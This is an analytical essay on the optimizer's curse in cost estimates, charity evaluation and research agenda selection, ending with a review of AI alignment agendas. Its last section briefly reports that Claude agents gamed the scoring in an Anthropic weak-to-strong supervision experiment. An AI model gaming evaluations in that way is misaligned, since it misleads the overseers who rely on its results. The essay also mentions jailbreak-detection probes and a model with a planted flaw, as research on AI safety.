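1. Identify a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Establish how the outcomes in that class were distributed, such as how far final costs exceeded estimates.
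3. Place the new project in that distribution.

Flyvbjerg retells Kahneman's story of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members privately estimated they would need between 18 and 30 months. When asked how similar teams had fared, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken at least seven years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and took eight more years.

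A planner who submits a cost estimate is implicitly forecasting an overrun of zero. Reference class forecasting moves that forecast toward the average overrun of the class. In its simplest form, it uses the class average itself, which sets α in the formula to zero and gives no weight to the planner's belief that this project will be different. Flyvbjerg allows an exception for planners with good reason to think they forecast much better than their predecessors. The method also widens the range of possible costs to match the outcomes of past projects.

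Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI calculated that cost estimates for British rail projects should be raised by 40% if the funder accepts an even chance of an overrun, and by 68% if it accepts a one-in-ten chance. A line first estimated at £4 billion would need a budget of £5.6 billion in the first case and £6.7 billion in the second. The larger figure is useful for setting aside money, but too high as a forecast of the line's typical cost.

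The uplift works whatever caused the past overruns, including optimism and deliberate understatement. It also covers the selection effect that Eliasson and Fosgerau simulated, because the reference class consists of projects that somebody chose. So a funder shouldn't add a separate allowance for choosing the cheapest of several bids unless it is choosing more strictly than past funders did. The uplift is probably too large for projects that lost, because it is based on projects that were chosen. Promoters who know the uplift in advance can lower their starting figures to cancel it.

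#### The Edinburgh tram

Forecasters first used reference class forecasting in practice in 2004, for the proposed Edinburgh Tram Line 2. The planners had estimated a cost of £320 million. The new forecast put the budget at £357 million for a 50% chance of an overrun and £400 million for a 20% chance. These increases are smaller than the rail uplifts suggest because the planners' estimate already included an allowance for contingencies. The forecasters applied the uplifts to the base cost of about £255 million, which avoided counting the same risk twice.

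Edinburgh never built Line 2 as planned. The city combined part of it with another route, and the line that opened in 2014, from the airport to the city centre, cost about £776 million. The route and the price level had both changed, so that cost doesn't show how accurate the cautious £400 million forecast for Line 2 was. One overrun wouldn't refute the forecast anyway, because it allowed a one-in-five chance of an overrun. But the case that introduced the method gives no evidence that it works.

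#### Budgets and rankings

Raising every cost estimate by the same percentage can make the budget more accurate, but it doesn't change which option has the lowest estimate. In the earlier example of two rail lines, a 40% uplift raises the northern line's estimate from $900 million to $1,260 million and the southern line's from $840 million to $1,176 million. The ministry now budgets nearly enough for the southern line's true cost of $1,200 million, but it still picks that line and so wastes $200 million.

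Uplifting all costs by the same percentage also doesn't change how projects rank by the ratio of benefits to costs, but it can change how they rank by benefits minus costs, since expensive projects lose more. Suppose one project offers benefits of 200 for a cost of 100, and another offers 130 for a cost of 40. The first has the larger net benefit, 100 against 90, but a 40% uplift reduces these to 60 and 74. An uplift can also show that a project isn't worth building.

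Separate uplifts for roads and rail would correct some of the bias between types of project. To correct the ranking within a type, the funder needs evidence about each estimate, such as an independent costing or the promoter's record on earlier projects.

### When the prior is itself a guess

A rail planner can use data from past lines, but a funder comparing attempts to prevent rare catastrophes, or to develop technologies that don't yet exist, has no such record. Christian Smith, formerly the lead analyst on the main cost-effectiveness models at the charity evaluator GiveWell, bases his objection on this lack of data in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019).

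Smith accepts that shrinkage may be an excellent solution for an organisation with plenty of past estimates and measured results. Most philanthropy has neither, because few programmes have been rigorously evaluated and many causes are new. Defenders of the correction then make up for the missing data, for example by treating all outcomes as equally likely or stating a gut feeling as a prior. Smith calls this a "wrong-way reduction", David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a neat method that requires something nobody has.

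His example of a "hazy" probability is the chance that someone will develop a working computer emulation of a human brain in his lifetime. His first thought is 1 in 10,000, his second is 1 in 100, and he settles on 1 in 1,000. If the value of a project depends on that figure, his first two answers imply values that differ by a factor of 100. He argues that when someone makes many such guesses and picks the cause that comes out best, that cause may look best only because of ignorance or error.

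GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky had already conceded that an explicit calculation is rarely reasonable. He preferred to state his intuition openly and let others challenge it, because a formal prior would leave out most of what he knew. Smith agrees with much of this but thinks calling the approach a Bayesian adjustment is misleading. He considers it ordinary critical thinking and thinks the mathematical name makes it sound more reliable than it is.

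One reply is that nobody can avoid having a prior. A chooser who takes an estimate at face value in effect sets α to 1, which assumes that true values vary without limit. That assumption is also a guess, and usually a worse one. In the example with the table of assumed spreads, every α between 0 and 1 brings the winner's figure closer to the truth on average than no correction does, but only if the prior mean is roughly right. If the chooser in that example used the correct α but a prior mean of $20 million instead of $50 million, the corrected value would be $15 million too low, a larger error than in the uncorrected estimate.

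Smith suggests comparing several models, surveying experts, learning more about the subject and funding some work with results that can be measured soon. These steps are sensible and help to the extent that they make estimates more accurate, but the curse still applies. If a chooser scores options by how many models rank them highly, some options will get high scores by luck, and the chooser will tend to pick those. A chooser can combine these steps with shrinkage by trying several defensible priors and checking whether the same option wins.

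Smith's objection is strongest when changing the prior changes which option ranks first, because the ranking then only reflects a guess. The calculation is still useful in that case, since it reveals that the evidence doesn't show which option is best. His argument is a good reason to distrust a precise corrected value for a speculative cause, but a weak reason to keep the uncorrected one, because the highest of many rough estimates is probably too high.

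### How GiveWell adjusts its estimates

GiveWell estimates how much good a charity does per dollar by multiplying figures such as the number of people who die of a disease, the share of deaths a treatment prevents and the cost of providing it. In a reply to GiveWell's critics, the researcher Adam Salisbury explains that GiveWell applies most of its scepticism to these inputs and not to the final result. He argues that staff have some idea what effect a treatment could plausibly have on people's income, but much less idea what a plausible cost-effectiveness figure would be.

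The largest adjustment he describes is for deworming. Follow-ups to one randomised trial found that treating children for parasitic worms raised their income as adults by about 10% a year. GiveWell multiplies this effect by 0.13, because no other study has replicated it and because the trial found much weaker effects on things that might explain the rise in income, such as years of schooling. With a prior mean of zero, a multiplier of 0.13 amounts to assuming that the error in such a result is typically about 2.6 times as large as the true effect. GiveWell barely discounts the evidence for seasonal malaria medicine, because it comes from several well-conducted trials that broadly agree.

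Salisbury admits that GiveWell had missed some cases. For each country, it had estimated how much insecticide resistance weakens bed nets by averaging mosquito tests, and in many countries the results ranged from 0% to 100%. It therefore reduced the estimated benefit of nets by 59% in Chad but only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. The error could have deprived Chad of funding for nets. Salisbury proposed shrinking each country's figure toward the regional average. Such mistakes become more likely as analysts divide data more finely by age, region and disease, since each division leaves fewer observations in each group and creates more figures that can look good by chance.

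Noah Haber, a winner of GiveWell's contest for criticism of its work, proposed a different safeguard. GiveWell would simulate the uncertainty in each programme's cost-effectiveness and rank programmes by a low percentile, such as the 20th. For a bed-net campaign in Uganda, GiveWell's best guess was that a dollar did 18 times as much good as a dollar given as cash, but the 25th percentile was only 7 times. Salisbury objects that the inputs already contain sceptical adjustments, so ranking by a low percentile would penalise uncertain programmes twice.

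Correcting twice can do as much damage as not correcting. If a programme is estimated to save 250 lives and the right α is 0.2, its corrected value is 50. An analyst who didn't know the figure had already been corrected and applied α again would get 10, and might reject the programme for a worse one. Analysts therefore need to find out what allowances a figure already contains before shrinking it.

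titotal doubts that GiveWell's approach is enough, because it examines each programme separately and makes no allowance for its own choice of the best ones. Dawid's argument answers this in principle, provided that every programme's estimate is calibrated. But calibrated inputs produce a calibrated result only if each one is a true average, not a most likely value, and if their errors are unrelated to each other. GiveWell also rarely learns the true value of an input. As Salisbury acknowledges, it can't tell whether 0.13 is too harsh or too generous.

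## How research agendas come to be chosen on optimistic estimates

A research agenda is a line of research with a stated goal and an account of how to reach it. People who commit to one usually have even less evidence than GiveWell does, because there are no results to measure yet. By the time an agenda is well established, several people or organizations have chosen it in turn, each relying on uncertain estimates.

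| Choice | Who estimates | Who chooses | What nobody observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher picks a topic | The researcher | The researcher | What the same person would have achieved on other topics |
| A funder picks proposals | Applicants and reviewers | The funder | What most of the rejected proposals would have produced |
| An organisation picks a strategy | Mostly the teams that would carry it out | The leadership | How the dropped strategies would have turned out |
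| One of several actors goes ahead | Every actor who considers it | Whichever actor is most optimistic | What those who held back privately thought |

The bias can build up over successive choices. Suppose ten researchers each estimate the value of ten equally good topics and propose the one with the highest estimate. If the funder accepts their estimates and picks the highest, the winning estimate is as inflated as if the funder had chosen from all 100.

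If reviewers make their own independent but equally noisy estimates of the ten proposals, and the funder chooses by those, the bias doesn't build up. The reviewers' estimate for the winner is then inflated only as much as the highest of ten estimates would be, and so is the applicant's.

Reviewers rarely judge a proposal independently, since they read the applicant's case and often share the applicant's assumptions. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) compares the review of proposals with the review of finished work. Reviewers of finished work may reward a researcher whose unusual beliefs led to surprising results, but reviewers of a proposal can judge it only by what they already believe. Funded agendas therefore tend to be ones that both the applicant and the reviewers found promising, and a mistake they share is unlikely to stop a proposal.

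### Rational people who overrate their own choice

Eric Van den Steen's *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (2004) showed that rational people can overrate their own choices. In his model, each person chooses, from several actions, the one they think is most likely to succeed. People have different priors, so they can disagree about an action's chances even given the same evidence. They are then more likely to choose an action whose chances they overestimated than one whose chances they underestimated.

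Suppose three researchers are choosing between three agendas, each of which truly has a 30% chance of success. The table shows each researcher's estimates of those chances, with their choices in bold.

| | Agenda X | Agenda Y | Agenda Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | **50%** | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Ben | 10% | **50%** | 30% | 30% |
| Carla | 30% | 10% | **50%** | 30% |
| Average | 30% | 30% | 30% | |

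None of the researchers is optimistic in general, and the group as a whole rates every agenda correctly. Yet each researcher works on an agenda they give a 50% chance, so together they expect 1.5 successes from their own work, while the true average is 0.9. Ana's estimates for the three agendas also add up to 0.9, so she would forecast the total correctly and be wrong only about how the successes will be distributed among the agendas.

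Ana also thinks she has chosen better than her colleagues, since she gives Ben's agenda 30% and Carla's 10%. Ben and Carla each think the same of their own choice. Van den Steen also shows that people in his model disproportionately believe they will outperform others.

The researchers will also explain failure differently. Suppose a sound approach still fails one time in five for outside reasons, such as a key colleague leaving, and an unsound approach always fails. If agenda X fails, Ana will put the chance that the approach was sound but unlucky at 25%, Carla at 11% and Ben at 3%. All three have reasoned correctly from their starting beliefs, but Ana has learned less from the failure than her colleagues think she should. An earlier working paper, *Skill or Luck?* (Van den Steen, 2002), discusses how such differences hinder learning.

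Shrinkage, as Ana would apply it, doesn't solve the problem, because the error is in her prior. Her 50% estimate already allows for noise in the evidence, so she doesn't expect to be disappointed. She would reach the right answer if she gave Ben's and Carla's opinions the same weight as her own, but in the model she has no reason to, because she thinks their priors are wrong.

How rational this is depends on whether people may reasonably keep different priors once they know that others disagree. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people with the same prior cannot disagree if their conclusions and their rationality are common knowledge among them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) point out in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. But a researcher who can't say why their own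 prior is better than a colleague's has little excuse for ignoring the colleague's view.

The three researchers can at least take their disagreement as a warning. If Ben and Carla had shared Ana's beliefs, all three would have chosen agenda X, and nothing in each other's opinions would have made them doubt the 50%.

### Why an agenda's own staff are too hopeful

Someone who wants to know an agenda's prospects will naturally ask the people working on it, who know the most about it but also joined because they thought it would work. Van Wesep argues in *The Quality of Expertise* (2016) that policy makers and managers should expect experts to be biased for this reason. Even if people's expectations about a question are right on average, those who decide to research it are the ones with high expectations.

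Suppose 90 researchers assess agenda X, which has a 30% chance of success. Thirty put its chance at 10%, thirty at 30% and thirty at 50%, and only the last thirty join. A funder who surveys the staff will hear "50%" from every one of them. Asking all thirty is no better than asking one, because only researchers who gave that estimate joined. If members who lose faith in the agenda leave, the remaining staff will be even more optimistic.

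Asking only those who stayed away would give an average of 20%, which is too low. The right figure is the average across everyone who considered the agenda, but a funder usually has no list of those people.

Van Wesep adds that the bias varies predictably with the question. In this example, it depends on how much people must give up to join. If they had to give up so little that those who put the chance at 30% joined too, the staff's average estimate would be 40%. An agenda that requires years of special training probably has more optimistic staff than one that people can try for a month.

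An organisation choosing its strategy has the same difficulty. If it employs Ana, Ben and Carla and asks each to assess their own agenda, all three will say 50%. These estimates are too high and don't help it choose between the agendas. If it asks all three to assess every agenda, the average estimate for each is 30%.

*The Pioneer's Curse* (Quiggin, 1992) described an early parallel in farming. When agriculture expands into a new region, the land often deteriorates. Quiggin argued that the people who settle there are those most optimistic about how robust the land is and how much it can support, so they overexploit it. A firm selected Quirk and Terasawa's pioneer projects from its own list, whereas Quiggin's pioneers select themselves. Their optimism determines both who goes and how hard they work the land. The first people to enter a new research field may likewise plan on a larger scale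 than its prospects justify.

### When one actor can decide for everyone

An overrated agenda mostly harms its own staff and funders. Optimism can do wider damage when any one of several actors can start an initiative that affects them all, a problem Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. In their model, every actor wants what is best for everyone and judges the initiative independently. It goes ahead if a single actor thinks it worthwhile, so whether it happens depends on the most optimistic estimate.

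One of their examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people could have brought them in, but the country had virtually no wild rabbits until 1859, when the grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting. He expected them to do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose the initiative's true value is V and there are N actors. F is the cumulative distribution of their errors, so F(−V) is the chance that one actor's estimate is not positive. Then:

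chance that somebody goes ahead = 1 − F(−V)^N

The table applies this to a harmful initiative, worth −1, and a beneficial one, worth +1. The errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Number of actors | Harmful initiative goes ahead | Beneficial initiative goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 29% | 97% |
| 5 | 58% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 82% | over 99.9% |

Nobody in this model is selfish or biased. As the group grows, the average of its estimates becomes more accurate, but the highest estimate becomes more inflated. If an initiative needs everyone's consent, the outcome depends instead on the most pessimistic estimate, and good initiatives are too likely to be blocked.

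The calculation also applies to a weak proposal that its author sends to one funder after another. If each of five funders would mistakenly support it 16% of the time, and they judge independently, at least one will fund it 58% of the time. A grant is therefore weaker evidence of merit if several other funders have rejected the proposal.

An actor can allow for the curse without consulting anyone. Their decision makes the difference only if everyone else has judged the initiative less favourably, which is a reason to reconsider. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an actor's estimate should be before they go ahead, assuming that true values and errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and that the average true value is zero. The estimate should be above zero for a lone actor, above 0.54 for each of two actors, and above 1 for each of four.

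Shrinkage alone would leave the threshold at zero, since halving a positive estimate doesn't make it negative. The number of actors matters here because they are all estimating the same thing, as with the laboratory that measures one treatment in ten batches and reports the best result.

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest sharing information, holding a majority vote or following existing laws and customs. Even letting the tallest actor decide would remove the bias, because height has nothing to do with optimism, but the group would still be exposed to that person's mistakes.

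Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support such restraint, since mavericks opposed by their contemporaries were responsible for much of what people now recognise as progress. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises this concession. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that scholars in past ages may have been too deferential, so that the unilateralist's curse offset their deference. They think this bias is weaker in science today, when researchers win prizes for originality.

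The table suggests that both sides can be right about different cases. Moving from one actor to five makes a good initiative almost certain to happen, but it also makes a bad one more than three times as likely. That may be acceptable for ordinary research, where failure wastes a grant and a few years' work, but it is not acceptable where a mistake could do serious, irreversible harm.

### Ratings of research ideas before and after the work

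People rarely carry out research ideas without first picking the ones that look best. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, carried out 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models without this selection step. Human experts had written 19, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had generated the other 24. Expert reviewers had already rated all the ideas in an earlier study.

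Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each one an idea within their preferred topics. The researchers spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper. A panel of 58 reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows the average scores out of ten.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
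|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. They ended up lower, although the final difference was not statistically significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once.

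The researchers assigned the ideas at random, so choosing highly rated ideas to carry out can't have caused the fall. But the AI system had already selected among its own ideas. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The human experts presumably chose from far fewer. If the ranking system and the human reviewers favored the same superficial features, both would have overrated the winners, and the AI ideas' ratings would have fallen further as a result.

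That explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed an idea would work when they scored it. Afterwards they could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. Some ideas had also changed. In six AI projects, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, though excluding those six didn't alter the conclusions.

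The study is more informative about how well ratings predict results. For effectiveness, the correlation between a proposal's score and the finished paper's score was 0.17 among the AI ideas and 0.02 among the human ones. For excitement, the correlation among the AI ideas was −0.32, so proposals rated more exciting tended to receive lower excitement scores as papers.

If scores vary about as much before the ideas are tried as after, a correlation of 0.17 means that an AI idea first rated 8 for effectiveness would be expected to score about 4.5 once someone has tried it. The average AI idea scored 4.1 after being tried, so picking the one rated 8 would have gained only about 0.4 points. This estimate is rough, because with only 24 ideas the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54, and noise in the final scores would have lowered the measured correlation.

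### Drug trials and grant proposals

Drug development allows a cleaner test of selection, because companies measure the same drug twice. They typically try it on a modest number of patients in a phase II trial and pay for a larger phase III trial only if the results look good. The phase III trial gives a fresh estimate of the drug's effect.

If the true effects of candidate drugs are normally distributed around zero and vary as much as the errors in phase II trials, the shrinkage formula gives an α of 0.5. The measured effects of the chosen drugs should therefore be, on average, half as large in phase III as in phase II, even if every trial was honest and well run.

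A drop in a drug's measured effect between phase II and phase III can be attributed to selection alone only if the trials are alike. Phase III trials may include a wider range of patients or measure a different outcome, such as survival instead of tumour size, and either change could make a drug look less effective. Counting how many drugs fail in phase III is even less useful, because a drug can have exactly the effect its developers expected and still fail because that effect was too small.

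Overpromising in grant proposals is hard to interpret. Applicants who admit in a survey that they exaggerate are reporting strategic misrepresentation, and their answers don't show how much selection adds to the overestimate. If funded projects deliver less than promised, the shortfall combines the effects of exaggeration, the applicant's choice of topic and the panel's choice of proposal.

A funder could measure how much the panel contributes to the gap between promises and results by awarding some grants by lottery among all eligible proposals. If the lottery winners fell short of their promises, the shortfall would come from the applicants, since the panel did not choose them. If the panel's picks fell further short, the difference would come from the panel's selection or from whatever made those proposals attractive, including bolder exaggeration.

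### Learning from other people's projects

Researchers and funders also judge an agenda by how similar work has turned out, but they mostly see work that somebody thought worth doing. In *Investment strategy and selection bias*, Jehiel (2018) modelled investors who look up past projects that gave them the same impression as the one they are considering, and invest if those projects paid off on average. The record includes only projects that somebody chose to carry out, often because of a strength that the new investor can't see, so the new investor expects too much.

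Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, tested this on 192 people in a Berlin laboratory. A project succeeded if three ten-sided dice totalled at least 22. Each participant saw one of the dice and decided whether to invest. In the later rounds an investment cost €1 and a success paid €3.40, so investing was worthwhile only if the chance of success was above 29%. Participants knew these rules. Someone who worked out the odds would invest only on a 9 or a 10, which comes up 20% of the time.

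Participants could also consult a record of the projects that two other people, who had each seen a different die, had invested in. Suppose those people invested whenever their die showed 6 or more. Among all projects where the participant's die shows 6, 15% succeed. Among those in the record, 30% do, because one of the hidden dice is known to be at least 6. A participant who trusts the record would therefore invest on a 6, and if everyone did the same, they would invest half the time.

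Barron and colleagues varied what the record included, with 48 people in each version. The table shows how often participants invested in the last five rounds.

| What the record contained | Share of investments made |
|---|---|
| All projects, including those nobody invested in | 28% |
| Only projects that others had invested in | 36% |
| The same, but one of the others was a computer that invested only in successes | 42% |
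| Only projects that others had invested in after seeing the same die as the participant | 29% |

Hiding the rejected projects raised investment by 8 percentage points. It would have risen by 30 points if participants had trusted the record completely, so they seem to have allowed for selection, but not enough. Selection can't explain why the 28% in the first row is above the ideal 20%.

The computer made the bias worse because it filled the record with successes that participants could not have picked out themselves. When everyone saw the same die, the bias nearly vanished, because the earlier investors had used no information that the participant lacked. A funder with excellent judgement could affect a research field as the computer affected the participants, since newcomers would see the funder's successes and underestimate how much those successes depended on what the funder knew.

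Investment can also reflect a taste for gambling, so Barron and colleagues ran a second experiment online with 1,000 people. It compared each person's investments with their choices in two lotteries with stated odds, one using the true odds and the other using the odds that the record suggested. The average score in the main version was −0.09, on a scale where 0 means investing as if one trusted the record completely and 1 means investing as if one knew the true odds. Using two dice instead of three made people less likely to take the record at face value, but many still did.

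## Judging alignment agendas adopted because they looked tractable

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. People can still check most of what current systems do, but much alignment research concerns future systems so much smarter than people that nobody could reliably check their work. No one has completed an agenda for aligning such systems, so a reviewer can't, as a rail planner can, look up how past estimates turned out.

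Alignment researchers also seldom publish cost estimates. They may instead give a number of years, a probability of success or a remark that a problem looks tractable. As with costs, the lowest number of years is the most attractive, while for probabilities it is the highest. Remarks are the hardest to correct, because one reader could take "pretty likely" to mean 60% and another could take it to mean 90%.

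### Three reasons an agenda can look easy

Suppose three teams each tell a funder that their agenda needs two years of work. Team A is right. Team B has overlooked a step and will need six years. Team C will reach its goal in two years, but that goal leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which will take someone another eight years.

Shrinkage helps with team B's wrong estimate, but team C's estimate is already right. Even a perfect record of similar projects would mislead the funder about team C, because it would show that such projects usually finish on time. The funder needs to ask how much of the problem would remain if the agenda fully succeeded.

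A funder who ranks agendas by how soon they could succeed will tend to pick ones that disappoint, either because their estimates were overoptimistic or because their goals were modest. Comparing agendas only by time to success overlooks differences in their goals, just as comparing rail lines only by cost overlooks that the cheapest one covers half the route.

### Soares on the "hard bits"

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research nonprofit, argued in July 2022 that most of the field resembled team C. He expects that an AI system's abilities will eventually generalise far beyond its training, while whatever made it behave well will not. He calls this the "sharp left turn", and he examined how more than a dozen plans would address it.

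One plan was to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares replied that nobody knows how to keep a highly capable system aimed at any chosen goal, and that truthfulness is harder to specify than most goals. The plan therefore assumed a solution to the problem it was meant to solve. Eric Drexler proposed dividing AI into narrow services, none of which would pursue goals of its own. Soares saw this as an attempt to avoid the problem.

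By his rough count, three approaches supported by MIRI addressed part of the hard problem, and one or two others might help if they succeeded far beyond his expectations. Two more could add a little safety if someone else solved the main problem. At least nine assumed the problem away or tried to get around it, and he predicted "death by problem not assailed".

He supported interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, but thought researchers were aiming at fairly achievable targets and could keep making progress on those without ever reaching the ambitious ones. An agenda can therefore meet all its milestones without making progress on the hard part of the problem.

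Soares's count is one informed person's opinion. He warned that he was probably misrepresenting some of the plans, and he had shown his summaries to only a few of the people concerned. He also had a stake in the answer, because his institute funded, or had offered to fund, almost everyone he thought was doing new work on the hard problem.

Several of the researchers Soares discussed replied. Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center was studying how to get an AI system to report what it knows, thought Soares's account of the hard part was too vague to guide research. Christiano's group wrote down specific ways a system might gain abilities outside ordinary training, such as searching internally for better strategies, and asked whether its methods would still work. He found real difficulties, but none that looked fatal. John Wentworth objected that making the problem concrete might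 be the hard part, though he largely accepted Christiano's answer that researchers learn what the underlying problem is by working through specific failures.

Rohin Shah, of Google DeepMind, agreed that the plans he favoured did little about a sharp left turn. He thought one was unlikely and was working on the problem in the form he expected it to take. If he is right, his agenda has the right goal and Soares is demanding a solution to a problem that won't arise.

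A reviewer therefore has to take a position on what the full problem is before putting an agenda in team C. It helps to write that position down, and to judge how likely the agenda is to succeed separately from how much of the problem it would solve if it did. Soares kept these judgements separate for Wentworth's own agenda. He expected it to fail, but thought it would solve a large part of the problem if it succeeded.

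### OpenAI's four-year goal

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains an unusually definite estimate of how long alignment research would take. It announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that aimed to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use many copies of it to do the remaining research.

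OpenAI gave three reasons for optimism: many ideas had shown promise in early experiments, measures of progress were improving, and researchers could study much of the problem on existing models. These are good reasons to expect progress, but they don't show how much progress the whole problem needs, and a four-year estimate depends on that.

In the announcement, which was also a recruitment notice, OpenAI told machine learning experts that this was "a tractable machine learning problem", but it also called the goal incredibly ambitious and said it might fail. Leike said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023 that the plan was "pretty likely going to work", partly because checking research is easier than producing it.

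OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left. Leike, who moved to the AI company Anthropic, said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. This is evidence about OpenAI as an organisation, but it doesn't show how long the work would have taken, because the project ended after ten months.

The state of the research since then is better evidence of how hard the problem is. In January 2026, Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that aligning systems whose actions people can't understand was still an unsolved problem, although he and many others had kept working on it for the two and a half years since the announcement. The four years don't end until July 2027, but the estimate looks optimistic, even allowing for the team ending early.

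### Sparse autoencoders

A language model represents far more concepts than it has neurons, so most of its neurons respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to rewrite the neurons' activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. They hope each feature will match a concept people can understand.

Researchers mostly expressed their hopes for this method in words rather than numbers. In 2025, Google DeepMind interpretability researchers Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained why they and much of their field had put so much effort into it. The most ambitious hope was that it would completely break a model down into clear concepts, including ones nobody had thought to look for. Early results showed far more structure than chance would produce. But nobody knows a language model's true concepts, so researchers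 couldn't check how many the method had found.

The team tested the method on a practical task, detecting harmful requests from users. It trained simple classifiers, called probes, on some kinds of jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to break its rules) and tested them on new kinds. Some probes used the autoencoder's features and others used the model's raw activity. The researchers had picked a task on which they thought the features might have an advantage, but the probes that used raw activity did better.

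Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders on tasks where these had first looked promising, such as spotting misleading patterns in data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built an artificial test with known true features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. The DeepMind team had by then turned to other research, after concluding that the method was unlikely to transform the field soon and might never do so.

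Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disputed part of this reasoning. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better probes, so the harmful-request test is weak evidence about whether the features are real. He thought some of the failures should lower expectations for interpretability in general. A member of the DeepMind team answered that the probing test was only one of many results behind the decision.

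Marks also noted that the right response depends on what a person expected. Those who had hoped for an exhaustive and accurate account of a model had a lot to revise. He had thought of sparse autoencoders as a rough sorting tool, and he still found them useful for that.

This case bears on the difficulty of only one method. It also fits the optimizer's curse, since a field that can't check its results will tend to concentrate on whichever method has the most striking ones. Nobody can confirm that explanation without knowing how the neglected methods would have turned out.

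### Interpretability by 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was much more hopeful about the same line of work. He credited sparse autoencoders with getting the field past an obstacle that had blocked it for a while, and he announced a goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

The essay also gives a slower forecast. Amodei would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035, interpretability will become, like an MRI scan, a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI. The earlier target was 2027 because he thought extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he wanted the tools to be ready.

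It makes no sense to shrink a date chosen because of need, since it doesn't estimate how long the work will take. To judge how hard Amodei thought the problem was, it is better to start from the bet and compare it with the evidence he gave. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, which would be about 3% at most of the billion or more concepts he thought it might contain. In another experiment, one team planted a flaw in a model and several others found it, some using interpretability tools. Marks reported that a simple search of the training data by meaning also did well in Anthropic's version of this exercise.

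As of early December 2026 the deadline hasn't passed, so the goal has been neither met nor missed. Missing it would be weak evidence that the problem is harder than Amodei believed, because his bet already allowed for a much later date.

### Having AI do the research

The plan OpenAI announced in 2023 is now popular at Anthropic. Leike wrote in January 2026 that an automated alignment researcher was "in sight". Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was already writing almost all of the team's research code and reading most of the records of model behaviour that people used to read. His stated reason for choosing this agenda puts it in team C's position. He argued that aligning a superintelligence might be extremely difficult, but that building a trustworthy AI researcher as good as a human one is much easier, and that researcher could work on the rest.

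In April 2026, Anthropic reported how well human researchers and Claude agents could train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. People may one day have to supervise systems smarter than themselves in a similar way. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full ability. Two human researchers scored 0.23 after seven days. A team of Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

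The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the improvement vanished when Anthropic tried it on a production model. Anthropic's technical report also describes the agents gaming the scoring in ways the researchers hadn't foreseen. The optimizer's curse could explain some of the lost improvement. The agents tried many ideas and kept whatever scored best on one pair of small models, so the winning score was probably inflated, and testing on the production model gave a fresh estimate. A method might also fail on a production model because it depends on something specific to small ones.

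Yudkowsky (2016), in *Goodness estimate biaser*, warned that an AI choosing among its own plans is subject to the optimizer's curse and will tend to favour the plans whose value it estimates least accurately. The bias could be worse in a more capable AI that searches through more plans.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a later experiment with better safeguards. Claude agents looked for ways to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The researchers then tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods still worked, and they beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

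These faults were suitable because public benchmarks already measure them. Chen and colleagues contrast them with tasks that are hard to supervise, where people could misjudge the work and miss an AI researcher's mistakes. When Anthropic announced the study in August, it called measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can do the measurable part of the work, but it provides little evidence about the rest.

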